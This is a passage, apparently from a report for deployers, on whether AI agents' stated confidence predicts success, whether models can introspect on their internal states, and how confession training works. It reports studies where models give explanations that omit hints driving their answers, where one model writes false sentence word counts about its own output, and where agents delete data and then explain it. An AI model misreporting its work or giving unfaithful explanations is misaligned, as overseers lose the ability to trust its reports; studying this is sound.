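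Suppose an agent states 90% confidence on each of 100 tasks and succeeds on 72, then states 60% confidence on each of another 100 and succeeds on 55. The gaps between confidence and success rate are 0.18 and 0.05, so the calibration error, which is their average, is 0.115. In the first group, each success adds 0.01 to the Brier total and each failure adds 0.81, for an average of 0.234. In the second, each success adds 0.16 and each failure adds 0.36, for an average of 0.25. The Brier score for all 200 tasks is 0.242.

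| Forecast | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own 90% and 60% | 0.115 | 0.242 | 0.59 |
| The overall success rate, 63.5%, for every task | 0 | 0.232 | 0.50 |
| The measured rates, 72% and 55%, in place of 90% and 60% | 0 | 0.225 | 0.59 |

A deployer who took the agent's figures at face value would do worse than one who ignored them and used the overall success rate for every task. But the tasks the agent rated at 90% succeeded more often than the others. The corrected figures keep that information and remove the bias, and they have the best Brier score of the three. A biased self-report can therefore still be useful to a deployer who has a record of past results to correct it with.

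The correction can also change the deployer's decision. If handing over a task is worthwhile only above an 80% chance of success, a deployer who believes the stated 90% hands over 100 tasks and 28 fail, while one who corrects it to 72% hands over none. If the threshold is 65%, a deployer using the corrected figures hands over the first group and keeps back the second. A deployer using only the overall success rate of 63.5% would keep back both.

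The example slightly overstates how well the correction works, because it uses the same 200 tasks to measure the success rates and to test them. A fair test would use new tasks. The middle row of the table also shows that a calibration error of zero is easy to get and may mean very little. In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026), a correction based on 1,000 examples cut GPT-5-mini's calibration error on one text-labelling task from 0.624 to 0.005, and its Brier score from 0.527 to 0.130. That is a large improvement, but on a task where about 15% of the labels were right, giving every label 15% confidence would also produce a Brier score of about 0.130. The two scores alone don't show that the model was more confident in its correct labels than in its incorrect ones.

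### What post-training did to calibration

In an early, optimistic paper, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic models, most of them only pretrained, with up to 52 billion parameters. When the models could see lettered options, the largest ones' token probabilities matched their success rates well, and calibration improved with size. But changing the format by replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse.

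For open questions, the researchers had a model write an answer, asked it whether that answer was true, and recorded the probability it gave to "true". They also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would know the answer. After training on trivia alone, the largest model's predictions had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions but only 0.61 on a task where the model had to supply the missing last word of a passage. Training on a wider range of tasks raised the AUROC on the missing-word task to 0.85. Two models of similar ability were each somewhat better at predicting their own knowledge than the other's, which is a small piece of evidence that models have privileged access to their own knowledge.

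GPT-4's token probabilities were poorly calibrated after post-training. Before it, their calibration error on part of MMLU was only 0.7%, according to *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which cites OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) for both findings. Probabilities from a post-trained model can still be useful. Kadavath and colleagues had found a similar problem in their own post-trained models, and largely fixed it on three sets of questions by flattening all the probabilities by the same amount. GPT-4 was also much better calibrated than GPT-3.5 on US medical exam questions in *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023). Answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5.

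The likely cause is that a model does best in pretraining by giving each possible next token its true probability, but does best in preference training by always producing the favoured answer, even if that answer is right only 70% of the time. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of one small open model, measuring confidence by how often repeated answers agreed in meaning. The pretrained version and the one trained on example dialogues were fairly well calibrated, but the version that had also gone through preference training was not. Writing out reasoning before the answer could also worsen calibration.

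### Recent models on exam questions

The models that deployers use today have gone through post-training and usually reason before they answer. Mei and colleagues tested four early reasoning models, released between December 2024 and February 2025, on five sets of questions and asked them to state their confidence in each answer as a percentage. The models seemed well calibrated on two older exams, where they got over 90% of the questions right. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen because GPT-4 had got them wrong at least once, they got fewer than 40% right but often stated confidence above 85%.

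A model whose stated confidence is always 90% will look calibrated on any exam where it gets 90% right. Mei and colleagues found something close to this. Across the five sets, calibration error fell almost exactly as accuracy rose for three of the models, and the link was looser only for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. More reasoning helped calibration where it also raised accuracy, but it made the models more confident on questions they got wrong however long they reasoned.

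Having a new session look for flaws in the first session's reasoning improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but worsened it for Claude. A deployer would have to test this method on the model they use.

The best results for models released in 2026 are better than earlier ones, but results still vary just as much between models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, which were kept private so that no model could have trained on them. A quarter of the questions were about facts that nobody could work out, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence would give a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, but five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing. The worst, at 0.367, was also a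 2026 model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Nearly all its stated confidences were either close to 25% or above 80%.

The one human tester, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105, about the same as the best models. But the Brier score depends on accuracy as well as self-knowledge. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 82.7% of the questions right, so it would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% confidence every time. The tester got 70.5% right and would have scored about 0.21 by always stating 70.5%. Varying confidence from question to question therefore improved the tester's score by about 0.10 and Gemini's by 0.04. A result from one tester is weak evidence about people in general.

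Newer models also err in both directions. In Lee's experiment on matching texts to their writers, Claude Fable 5 was underconfident and DeepSeek V4 was badly overconfident. Subtracting a standard amount from their stated confidence to correct for overconfidence would have made DeepSeek's figures more accurate but Claude's less accurate.

### Asking about effort and ability

Confidence may not be the best rating to ask a model for. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 38 tasks in eight areas, including coding, mathematics, science and inferring people's intentions. After each answer, the model rated seven things from 1 to 10: its confidence, the effort the task took, its ability, its understanding, how pleasant the task was, its self-esteem and the task's relevance to its goals. The researchers measured how well each rating separated right answers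 from wrong ones, counting high effort as a sign of failure.

Ratings of effort and ability matched or beat confidence in most settings. On average, the best single rating for each model had an AUROC 7 to 10 percentage points higher than confidence. Part of that margin comes from picking the best of seven ratings after seeing the results, so a deployer who chose one in advance should expect a smaller one. Effort was most often the best rating, especially on reasoning tasks. Confidence and ability did better on recall tasks, which makes sense, since a model can fail to recall a fact without much effort. The ratings of pleasantness, self-esteem and goals were nearly useless.

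It is unclear what "effort" refers to in a language model, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues take no position on whether the ratings reflect any internal monitoring. The ratings do seem to contain some information about the particular model, beyond how hard a question looks, which a different model could judge. Most of their predictive value remained when the researchers controlled for difficulty ratings from an outside source and for the length of the question and answer. Larger models also reported less effort on the same tasks. However, another model that read the same answers might have found the same information.

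Averaging all seven ratings predicted failure worse than confidence alone. A statistical model that weighted each rating based on past results did better, raising AUROC on hard tasks by an average of about 11 points for commercial models and 17 for open ones. Here too, the self-reports become more useful once the deployer has a record of outcomes.

The researchers also let models decline to answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 28% of the hard questions right when it had to answer all of them. When it could decline, it was right on 32% of those it answered, and on 39% if it first considered how much effort the task would take. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy hardly changed, from 52.4% to 53.0%. Its ratings had some predictive value, but it rarely declined.

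### Forecasts before, during and after long tasks

An agent's task may take dozens of steps, so a deployer can ask the agent to forecast its success at several points. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) began by asking models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python problems before attempting it. Every model was overconfident, but most gave somewhat higher estimates for the problems they could solve.

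The researchers then gave ten models 499 repair tasks from real software and asked them after every step to forecast whether they would succeed. Only four models were significantly better at telling their future successes from their failures at the end than at the first step, although the researchers had expected forecasts to improve as the models learned more about each task. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, because their confidence gradually rose even on the repairs they went on to fail.

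Experiencing failure helped some models. In a third experiment, a model received nine job offers in a row, each paying a dollar for success and charging a dollar for failure, and half of the jobs were too hard for it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to turn down about half of the offers and made a profit. It had become more cautious but was hardly any better at telling which jobs it could do. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly every job and roughly broke even.

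*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 harder software tasks. A second agent built on the same model made the forecasts, and it could read the code but not run it.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average forecast after the attempt | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC after, told to look for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
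| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Seeing the finished work did not improve the reviewing agent's confidence estimates and may have made them worse. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a tidy-looking repair raised the agent's confidence, whereas before it saw a solution it had given more weight to the difficulty of the task. With 100 tasks, the differences in AUROC between the columns could be due to chance, but the overconfidence is far too large to be.

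Claude's mid-task forecasts show why calibration and discrimination need separate scores. Its average forecast fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 37% at halfway and 17% at three quarters. The halfway forecast was much closer to the actual success rate of 27% than the first forecast was. But forecasts fell about as much on tasks Claude went on to solve as on those it failed, and their AUROC dropped from 0.62 to 0.52. A deployer who stopped every run in which Claude's confidence had fallen would have stopped nearly every run.

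Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs lowered the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. For GPT, the instruction lowered the forecasts for good and bad repairs alike. A statistical correction of the original forecasts did better, with an error of 0.01, but GPT's forecasts still distinguished good repairs from bad ones as poorly as before. For Claude and Gemini, the forecasts fell further for the bad repairs, so the instruction may have drawn out some information about which repairs were bad.

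Li and colleagues' results for web research are much more encouraging, at least at the end of a run. Final confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85, although no measure exceeded 0.60 at the halfway point. Agents often abandon one line of search for another, and their confidence in an abandoned line is a poor predictor of whether the final answer is right. The models, which included the 2026 releases Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.5, were still badly overconfident. Their final stated confidence averaged 65%, but only about a third to a half of their answers were right.

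Stated confidence at the end of a run was below 80% in 46% of failed runs, and 95% of the runs that ended below that level had failed. Since 62% of all runs failed, low final confidence was roughly 12 times as likely in a failed run as in a successful one. At the halfway point, low confidence was only about 1.3 times as likely in runs that later failed as in runs that succeeded. For the same number of steps, restarting runs that ended with low confidence also produced more right answers than interrupting runs when confidence dipped.

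It is unclear why final confidence was so informative in one study and so uninformative in the other. The kind of task can't be the whole explanation, because three of Li and colleagues' models reached 0.79 to 0.87 on command-line tasks. Those agents had run commands and seen the results, and the agents doing web research had found, or failed to find, a page confirming their answer. Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers had only a proposed repair to read. If this difference in evidence is the reason, the useful part of an agent's final confidence comes from evidence in its transcript, which the deployer can also inspect.

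These scores may also partly reflect the difficulty of the tasks rather than the quality of the attempt. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, separated the two by training an agent in a simulated household to match its confidence at each step to the eventual outcome. Training cut the agent's calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12. From the first step, the trained agent's confidence was informative about which tasks it would fail, but it was much less informative about which of several attempts at the same task would succeed. Such confidence is therefore more useful to a deployer choosing which tasks to hand over than to one deciding whether to accept a particular result.

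Newer agents have trouble even with the simpler task of predicting how long they will take. *AgentTime* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to stop after about 30 minutes on a set of programming tasks, almost regardless of their complexity. It usually predicted that it would take longer, and its predictions grew as it received more information. A deployer who had timed a few earlier runs could have forecast more accurately by predicting 30 minutes every time.

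### From a benchmark to a deployer's own tasks

A published calibration score is an average over one mixture of tasks. Suppose an agent states 90% confidence for both formatting reports and moving databases, but succeeds 95% of the time at the first and 60% at the second. On a test with six formatting jobs for every database job, its overall success rate is 90%, so its calibration error is zero. A deployer who uses it only to move databases will see it fail 40% of the time.

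Exam questions also differ from work tasks in ways that affect the model's confidence. An exam question usually has one right answer, often among options on the page, and Kadavath and colleagues found that even a "none of the above" option made calibration worse. A deployer's task may depend on information the model doesn't have when it makes its forecast, such as permissions, undocumented settings or a customer's unstated wishes. The deployer may also define success differently. An agent may correctly predict that its repair will pass every test, but the deployer may still count the repair as a failure because nobody wants to maintain it.

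To test whether an AI system's stated confidence matches its success, a deployer can record the stated confidence and the outcome for the deployer's own tasks, separately for each main kind of work. The record needs to be fairly large. For example, if the system states 90% confidence on 100 tasks and 72 succeed, its long-run success rate at that confidence level could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 81%.

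### Why an average score hides a rare disaster

Suppose an agent states 98% confidence of success on each of 1,000 tasks, and 980 succeed. Its calibration error is zero and its Brier score is 0.0196. Now suppose 19 of the 20 failures cost $50 each to fix and the other destroys a database worth $1 million. That single failure accounts for 99.9% of the loss, but both scores would be the same if it had also cost $50, because neither takes the cost of failures into account.

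Asking the agent specifically for the chance that a task will destroy data does not solve the problem if the deployer then averages the scores. Over these 1,000 tasks, an agent that always answers 0% gets a Brier score of 0.001, and one that answers 50% before the disaster and 0% otherwise gets 0.00025. The second agent's warning could have saved the database, but it improves the score by only 0.00075, compared with 0.017 from correcting the routine forecasts in the earlier example.

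A deployer therefore needs to score forecasts of severe failures separately, on tasks where such failures could realistically occur, and count how many failures the agent warned about and how many false alarms it gave. Ordinary work will rarely supply enough cases, so the deployer can create more by running the agent in a disposable copy of the deployer's systems, on tasks like those that have led to deletions before.

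## Testing whether models can observe their own internal states

A deployer can check a forecast against the outcome but cannot check an explanation this way. If an agent deletes a table and says it mistook the table for the test copy, the table is gone whether or not the explanation is true. The log already shows what the agent read and did. The explanation adds to the log only if the cause of the deletion also produced the explanation, so that an agent with a different reason would have given a different one. Otherwise, a second model could have supplied the same explanation from the log.

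A model could do better only if it had some access to its own computation. Researchers have tested for such access by changing the computation in a known way and asking the model about it.

### Injecting a concept

As a model processes text, each layer of its network represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic altered these numbers in Claude models and tested whether the models could detect the change. The main experiment had five steps.

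1. Lindsey asked the model to tell him about a word, such as "bread", and recorded the activations just before it answered. Subtracting the average for other words left a pattern that roughly represents the concept of bread.
2. In a new conversation, he told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its activations and would do so on some trials.
3. He asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about.
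4. On injection trials, he added the pattern to the activations at one layer, from just before the question until the end of the answer. On control trials he added nothing. The model's instructions and question were the same in both.
5. Another Claude model graded the answers. To succeed, an answer had to be coherent, claim a detection, name the right concept, and make the claim before mentioning the concept.

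The model must report an injected thought before it mentions the subject of that thought. Otherwise it could identify the thought by reading its own output, as any other reader could. For example, in one trial the model denied detecting anything, described its mental state as "my typical amphitheaters", and only then reported an injected thought about amphitheaters.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. None of the commercial Claude models raised a false alarm in 100 control trials, though with that many trials the true false-alarm rate could still be about 3%. Even at that rate, the model would be more than six times as likely to report an injection when there was one as when there wasn't. The lack of a report is much weaker evidence, because the model reports nothing in 80% of injection trials and nearly all control trials. A deployer who started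 at even odds would still put the chance of an injection at 44% without a report.

Lindsey counts a report as introspective if it meets four criteria. It must be accurate. It must be grounded, so that a different internal state would have produced a different report. The state must influence the report internally, not through text the model has already written. The model must also represent the fact that it is in the state before reporting it, rather than just output a word that the injection has made likely. The experiment provides only indirect evidence for the fourth criterion. The model had to say "yes" to a question about injection before naming anything, and injecting the same patterns did not make it say "yes" to unrelated questions whose answer was "no".

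The wording of the question mattered a great deal. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without explaining the experiment, injection raised the share of affirmative answers from 20% to 42%, but just two answers in 50 suggested that the model had detected the concept. A deployer questioning an agent after an accident faces this harder case, because nobody can tell the agent which internal event to look for.

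Lindsey gives substantial caveats. The models usually failed, the mechanism could be shallow and specialised, and models never encounter injected patterns in ordinary use. The models also described the injected thoughts as intrusive or overly intense, but the experiment could not verify those details. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, the newest model he tested, did best. More capable successors may therefore do better, although ability and success were not closely related among the other models.

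### "Did you mean to do that?"

In another experiment, Lindsey gave the model a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and then wrote the model's answer himself, using an unrelated word such as "bread". When he asked the model whether it had meant to say that word, it usually called it an accident.

He then repeated the test, but injected the concept of bread into the activations from before the answer. The model accepted the word as its own more often. Injecting a different concept, or injecting bread after the answer, did not have the same effect. The model was apparently comparing the word with its earlier activations, which are not visible in the transcript.

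This is some of the best evidence that a model's account of its own behavior can draw on information about its internal states. But the model also made up an explanation for why bread had come to mind, when the real cause was Lindsey's injection. The same reply could therefore contain a grounded claim about intention and an invented reason.

### Detecting that something is wrong without knowing what

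Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the main experiment on two large open models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. Among coherent answers, Qwen reported an injection in up to 54% of trials, depending on the layer, and Llama in up to 32%. Neither model falsely reported an injection in a few dozen control trials. Qwen named the right concept in at most 14% of trials, and Llama in at most 13%.

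The models' wrong guesses had little to do with the concepts the researchers had injected. Qwen named a wrong concept 4,733 times, and 75% of those guesses were "apple". Llama's most common wrong guess was also "apple". If the models had partly recognised the injected concept, their errors should have been related to it.

Two further experiments tested detecting an injection separately from naming the injected concept. When the researchers put the concept word into the conversation beforehand, correct naming improved more than detection did. When they stopped the injection just before Qwen began to answer, Qwen detected about as many injections, but it mentioned the right concept far less often if the injection was at middle or later layers. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is. Correct guesses come mostly from the injection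 pushing the model towards talking about the concept.

An agent's explanation of an accident could arise in the same way, with "carelessness" or "I guessed" in place of "apple", though nobody has shown that it does. But the experiment shows that a model can detect a real internal signal and give a conventional account of its content, so detecting the signal doesn't show that the account is true.

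Some of the reported detections were also false. At many layers, the models answered "yes" just as often when the researchers asked whether a different model had received an injection. Even at one of the better layers, Qwen reported in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injections more often than either, so Lederman and Mahowald still tentatively conclude that open models seem able to introspect.

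### Is it introspection or an anomaly alarm?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that concept injection tests privileged access, since the text contains no sign of the injection, but they dispute what the model detects. In Lindsey's design, "somebody altered my activations" and "something here is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials, so a correct answer cannot show which of the two the model is detecting.

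The researchers added a third kind of trial, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. This made the input strange without directly altering the activations. When the only choices were "injection" and "no injection", Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported an injection on these trials. When the researchers added "manipulated text" as a third choice, neither model could reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart. Llama favoured "injection" whatever had happened, and Qwen favoured "nothing".

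Singh and colleagues hold that introspection in the strong sense also requires the model to represent something about its own representations. Their counterexample is a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed some size. The rule's report would be accurate and have the right cause, but the rule would not be monitoring anything in their sense. They conclude that passing the test doesn't establish introspection, not that models lack it.

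Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, reject part of this objection. They argue that detecting an internal anomaly counts as introspection under Lindsey's criteria, as long as the report is grounded and internal. Their test was also harder to pass by detecting only that something was abnormal. They injected a concept at one of ten positions in a text, or at none, and the model had to name the position in its first token. Three smaller models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families named the correct position in 44% to 66% of injection trials on average, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions. Putting the concept's name in the text at that position, without an injection, did not produce the same accuracy.

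The researchers traced the reports to two small groups of attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between tokens. One group affects whether the model reports a change, and the other helps select the position. Resetting the first group to its state without an injection suppressed reports even when the second group still carried the location. A model can therefore answer "none" while its network contains information that supports a different answer. Similarly, Lederman and Mahowald found that the probability of "yes" rose in the middle layers of models that went on to say "no".

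False alarms depended heavily on how Zou and colleagues labelled the ten positions. Llama wrongly reported an injection in 3% of trials without one when the labels were the letters A to J in order, but in 87% when they were the digits 0 to 9 in random order. The question was the same in both cases, so a rate measured with one answer format may be useless for another.

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, tested how hard it is to locate a change injected into a model's activations. They altered the activations for one of nine sentences in OLMo 3 32B, an open model with public versions from throughout its training. Early in training, a simple classifier that read the activations identified the altered sentence 98% of the time, while the model's own answers were no better than chance. By the end of pretraining, the model identified the sentence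 90% of the time. The classifier did better than chance even on an untrained network with random weights.

Injection evidently leaves a trace that is easy to detect. A model that learns to detect it may have no access to anything subtler, such as which consideration determined a decision. Rubin and colleagues did not show that the model uses the same trace as the classifier, and their result doesn't rule out wider access to internal states. But it does mean that a high score on this task is a poor reason to expect wider access.

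### Comparing a model's self-knowledge with an outsider's

Other researchers test for privileged access without altering activations, by checking whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than other models do. The strongest evidence for such access comes from Binder et al., whose method an earlier section described. After training on its own answers, Llama 3.1 70B predicted properties of new ones, such as the second character, with 48.5% accuracy. GPT-4o, trained on the same facts about Llama, reached 31.8%. In the reverse test, GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy and Llama predicted it with 36.6%, so a difference in general ability cannot explain both results.

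Binder et al. then trained GPT-4o to imitate some of another model's answers, which also changed its behaviour on other prompts. Where the old and new behaviour differed, GPT-4o's predictions about itself matched the new behaviour in 35.4% of cases and the old in 21.7%, although nobody had trained it on new predictions. They suggest that the model works out its answer without writing it down, then reports the property it was asked about. This would give it an advantage over outsiders, but only for answers short enough to work out in a single step. The models could not predict the main character of a story they would write. In predicting whether a user's doubts would make Llama change its answer, Llama was 74.5% accurate and GPT-4o was 76.5% accurate.

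Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, found a self-advantage without any special training. Their benchmark, Introspect-Bench, asks a model to:

- predict a given word of its own response;
- predict which side it would take in an ethical dilemma after reasoning at length;
- identify which of several paraphrased questions had produced one of its answers;
- write clues to a secret word that a fresh copy of itself can solve.

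Models had to answer without writing out their reasoning. Across the tasks, models were generally better at answering questions about themselves than other models were at answering questions about them, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021).

When Naphade and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to predict its eventual choice in a dilemma, its quick prediction was closer to its reasoned choice than its quick answer to the dilemma was. They interpret this as access to its own long-term behaviour. However, when they examined the same effect in a smaller Qwen model, they found that the request to predict spread the model's attention more widely over the text, which they suggest leads to a more careful analysis of the dilemma. More careful analysis would also bring the model closer to its reasoned choice, even if it had no access to its own behaviour.

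The main evidence against privileged access comes from *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025). The researchers tested 21 open models on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. They measured which sentence each model gave the higher probability, and also asked the model which was better. If models can consult their own probabilities, a model's answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of any other model, however similar.

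The more similar two models were, the better one's answers matched the other's probabilities, but a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than this similarity would predict. Some of the comparison models differed only in the random numbers used to start their training, and a model's answers matched the probabilities of such a model about as well as its own. A second experiment, on predicting the next word, gave the same result. Even within one model, the correlation between answers and probabilities on the grammar task never exceeded 0.25.

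Song and colleagues suggest that Binder et al. found an advantage because they trained their models to predict themselves and did not control for similarity. GPT-4o is a very different system from Llama, and might predict it poorly for that reason alone. The two sides would expect different results if someone repeated the training with a near-identical model as the outside predictor. If that model predicted the original as well as the original predicted itself, the advantage would come from similarity. The same objection applies to Introspect-Bench, whose comparison models come from several developers.

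Much of the remaining disagreement arises because studies test different abilities. A model could be able to work out its next word, consult its probabilities for a sentence or detect a pattern injected into its activations without being able to do the other two, and these abilities need not share a mechanism. *Strangers to Themselves* tested another ability, forecasting habits across many situations. Lindsey disagrees with Lederman and Mahowald less than their titles suggest, since Lindsey also thinks that detecting the injection is the interesting part and that naming the concept afterwards is unsurprising.

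### Right for an unrelated reason

A report can be accurate without depending on the state it describes. Suppose an agent has learned that most accidental deletions happen because somebody confuses test and production systems. It is usually right when it gives this explanation, but it gives it after every deletion, including one caused by a faulty script.

In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) study this problem, known as causal bypass, in a setting where they know the correct answer. They trained small models, mainly Llama 3.2 1B, to report the activity of a single neuron (one unit in the network) at a particular word. After ordinary training on correct examples, the reports closely matched the neuron's natural activity.

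The researchers then overwrote the neuron's value while the model was running. For neurons in later layers, and words well before the question, the model's reports no longer followed the value. The model had learned to infer from the text how active the neuron would normally be, without using the neuron's actual value. A test of accuracy alone would have made this look like introspection.

The researchers used *interventional training* to make the shortcut fail during training. In some examples, they replaced the neuron's value with a random number and trained the model to report that number. They mixed these with ordinary examples and penalized changes to the model's other outputs. The model's reports then followed both natural and replaced values, and were more accurate on unfamiliar material such as Bengali text, where the shortcut was less reliable.

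The method teaches a narrow skill. A model trained on some neurons could report them at new positions in the text but could not report neurons or layers missing from its training. To train an agent to report that it has mistaken one table for another, developers would also have to overwrite the activations that amount to that mistake, and nobody knows which of a large model's activations, if any, those are. Another way to train honest reports is to reward models for confessing faults, which the next section covers.

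### Testing for a shared cause

Atkinson and colleagues tested whether models could draw on their internal states to report something closer to a reason, namely how heavily they weighted each factor in a choice. They trained models from the Qwen3 family to make choices for 100 fictitious characters, each with hidden preferences. One character, Gregor Samsa, chose between washing machines using fixed weights for five features, including noise and price. Training showed the model which machine to choose but not the weights. In a separate session, the researchers asked the model how heavily it had weighted each feature. The weights were random, so the model could not infer them from common sense.

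The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, learned to choose well long before it could describe how it was choosing. The table shows two stages of its training.

| Training steps | Correlation of its choices with the intended preferences | Correlation of its stated weights with its choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Nobody had trained it to describe its preferences, so the accurate descriptions emerged from practice at choosing. Smaller models became about as good at choosing but never learned to describe their choices accurately, and two of them gave descriptions that tended to be the reverse of what they did. Skill at a task is therefore no evidence that a model can explain how it does the task. (With written reasoning switched on, the large model's descriptions were fairly accurate throughout, though the researchers checked this on only one training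 run.)

The researchers found that the later version of the network stored the preferences five or six layers earlier than the first version did. They suspect that this put the information where the parts that produce descriptions could use it. Consistent with this, a 14-billion-parameter model that had failed to describe its choices did much better when they trained only its earlier layers.

They then tried to identify which models reported accurately, without reading the reports. For 32 pairs of models, one accurate and one inaccurate, they measured how much each trained component contributed to choosing and how much to describing. If choosing and describing share a cause, the same components should matter for both. The average similarity between the two sets of contributions was 0.34 for the accurate models and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. Switching on the components that mattered most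 for one task also reproduced much more of the other task in the accurate models than in the inaccurate ones.

This is the most direct test yet of the property a deployer cares about, but it can't certify a particular agent. The scores of the two groups overlap, so a low score is only weak evidence against a model. A model could also be accurate through causal bypass. The test requires access to the weights, and it has been demonstrated only for small additions to a single open model with simple, numerical preferences.

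### Planting the cause in the text

A simpler test requires no access to the model's internals. Researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer much more often than chance would explain, the hint probably caused the switch, and researchers can check whether the model's explanation mentions the hint.

In an early study, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues added hints to prompts, such as a user's suggested answer or a set of worked examples in which the right answer was always "A". Hints towards wrong answers reduced the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by up to 36 percentage points. The models' explanations almost never mentioned the hints and gave plausible arguments for the wrong answers. Models that write out long reasoning acknowledged hints more often,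 but still less than half the time. In a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek R1 in about 39%. Those models are now old, and current ones may acknowledge hints more often. Tang and colleagues still cited both studies in 2026 as evidence that long reasoning does not always match a model's internal decision process.

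A model that leaves a hint out of its explanation may still have had access to the hint's influence on its answer. Training may have taught it to explain answers by arguing from the merits of the question, so it would omit the hint even if some part of the network registered its influence. Either way, the deployer gets an explanation that omits what drove the answer.

Deployers can run this experiment on their own agents. Suppose an agent deletes a storage volume in 2 of 50 test runs. The deployer then adds a misleading comment to a configuration file saying that the volume holds only temporary data, and the agent deletes it in 30 of 50 runs. The comment probably caused about 28 of those deletions. If the agent mentions the comment in only 12 of its 30 explanations, it has left out the main cause more than half the time. The deployer should also add an irrelevant comment in other runs and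 count how often the agent blames it, to check whether the agent blames any comment it finds, even one that didn't affect its behavior.

### From an injected word to a deleted database

It is much harder for an agent to explain why it deleted something than for a model to detect an injected concept. In the injection experiments, the researchers chose one state, made it unusually strong, and asked about it while it was present or shortly afterwards. A deletion may result from dozens of steps, and the agent may have to explain it hours later. The experiment with "bread" suggests that a model can still draw on its earlier activations while the session is intact, but those activations are gone once the software has replaced the session with a summary.

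Models can sometimes tell that their processing has been disturbed. This is the best-supported form of self-observation, but it would not help with most accidents. An agent that mistakes the production database for the test copy may be processing normally. Deleting the database would look to it like an ordinary step, and an alarm for unusual activations would have nothing to detect. The agent would learn of the mistake from error messages or the user, and would then explain it using the same evidence as everyone else.

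None of these experiments has tested whether a commercial agent can report the actual cause of a destructive action. Until one does, an agent's explanation, such as "I mistook it for the test copy," deserves about as much weight as the same diagnosis from another competent model that has read the log. The explanation may well be right and is easy to obtain, so it is a reasonable first hypothesis for the deployer to test.

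## Training a model to report its own faults

In December 2025 OpenAI described a way to train a model to report when it has broken its instructions. OpenAI calls these reports confessions. They cover what a model did, which is easier to check than the reasons discussed in the previous section.

### How confession training works

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the method, which researchers tried on a version of GPT-5 Thinking.

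1. The model answers a request in the ordinary way.
2. A system message, which comes from the developer's software and not from the user, tells the model to write a report on that answer.
3. In the report, the model lists every instruction the answer should have followed, including unstated ones. It assesses whether the answer followed each of them, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.
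4. A separate model, the judge, scores the report for completeness and accuracy.
5. Training makes high-scoring reports more likely. The score has no effect on the reward for the answer, so the model loses nothing by admitting a fault.

The ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* reports that the researchers applied this training 25% of the time, on different examples from those used for ordinary tasks.

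In one example, a user asked for a letter from a famous chef in which the sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, although the real counts were different. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the requirement.

The judge does not need advance information about whether an answer broke the rules, so developers can use the method on almost any training task. However, a mistaken judge can reward a false report.

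### What the published error rates measure

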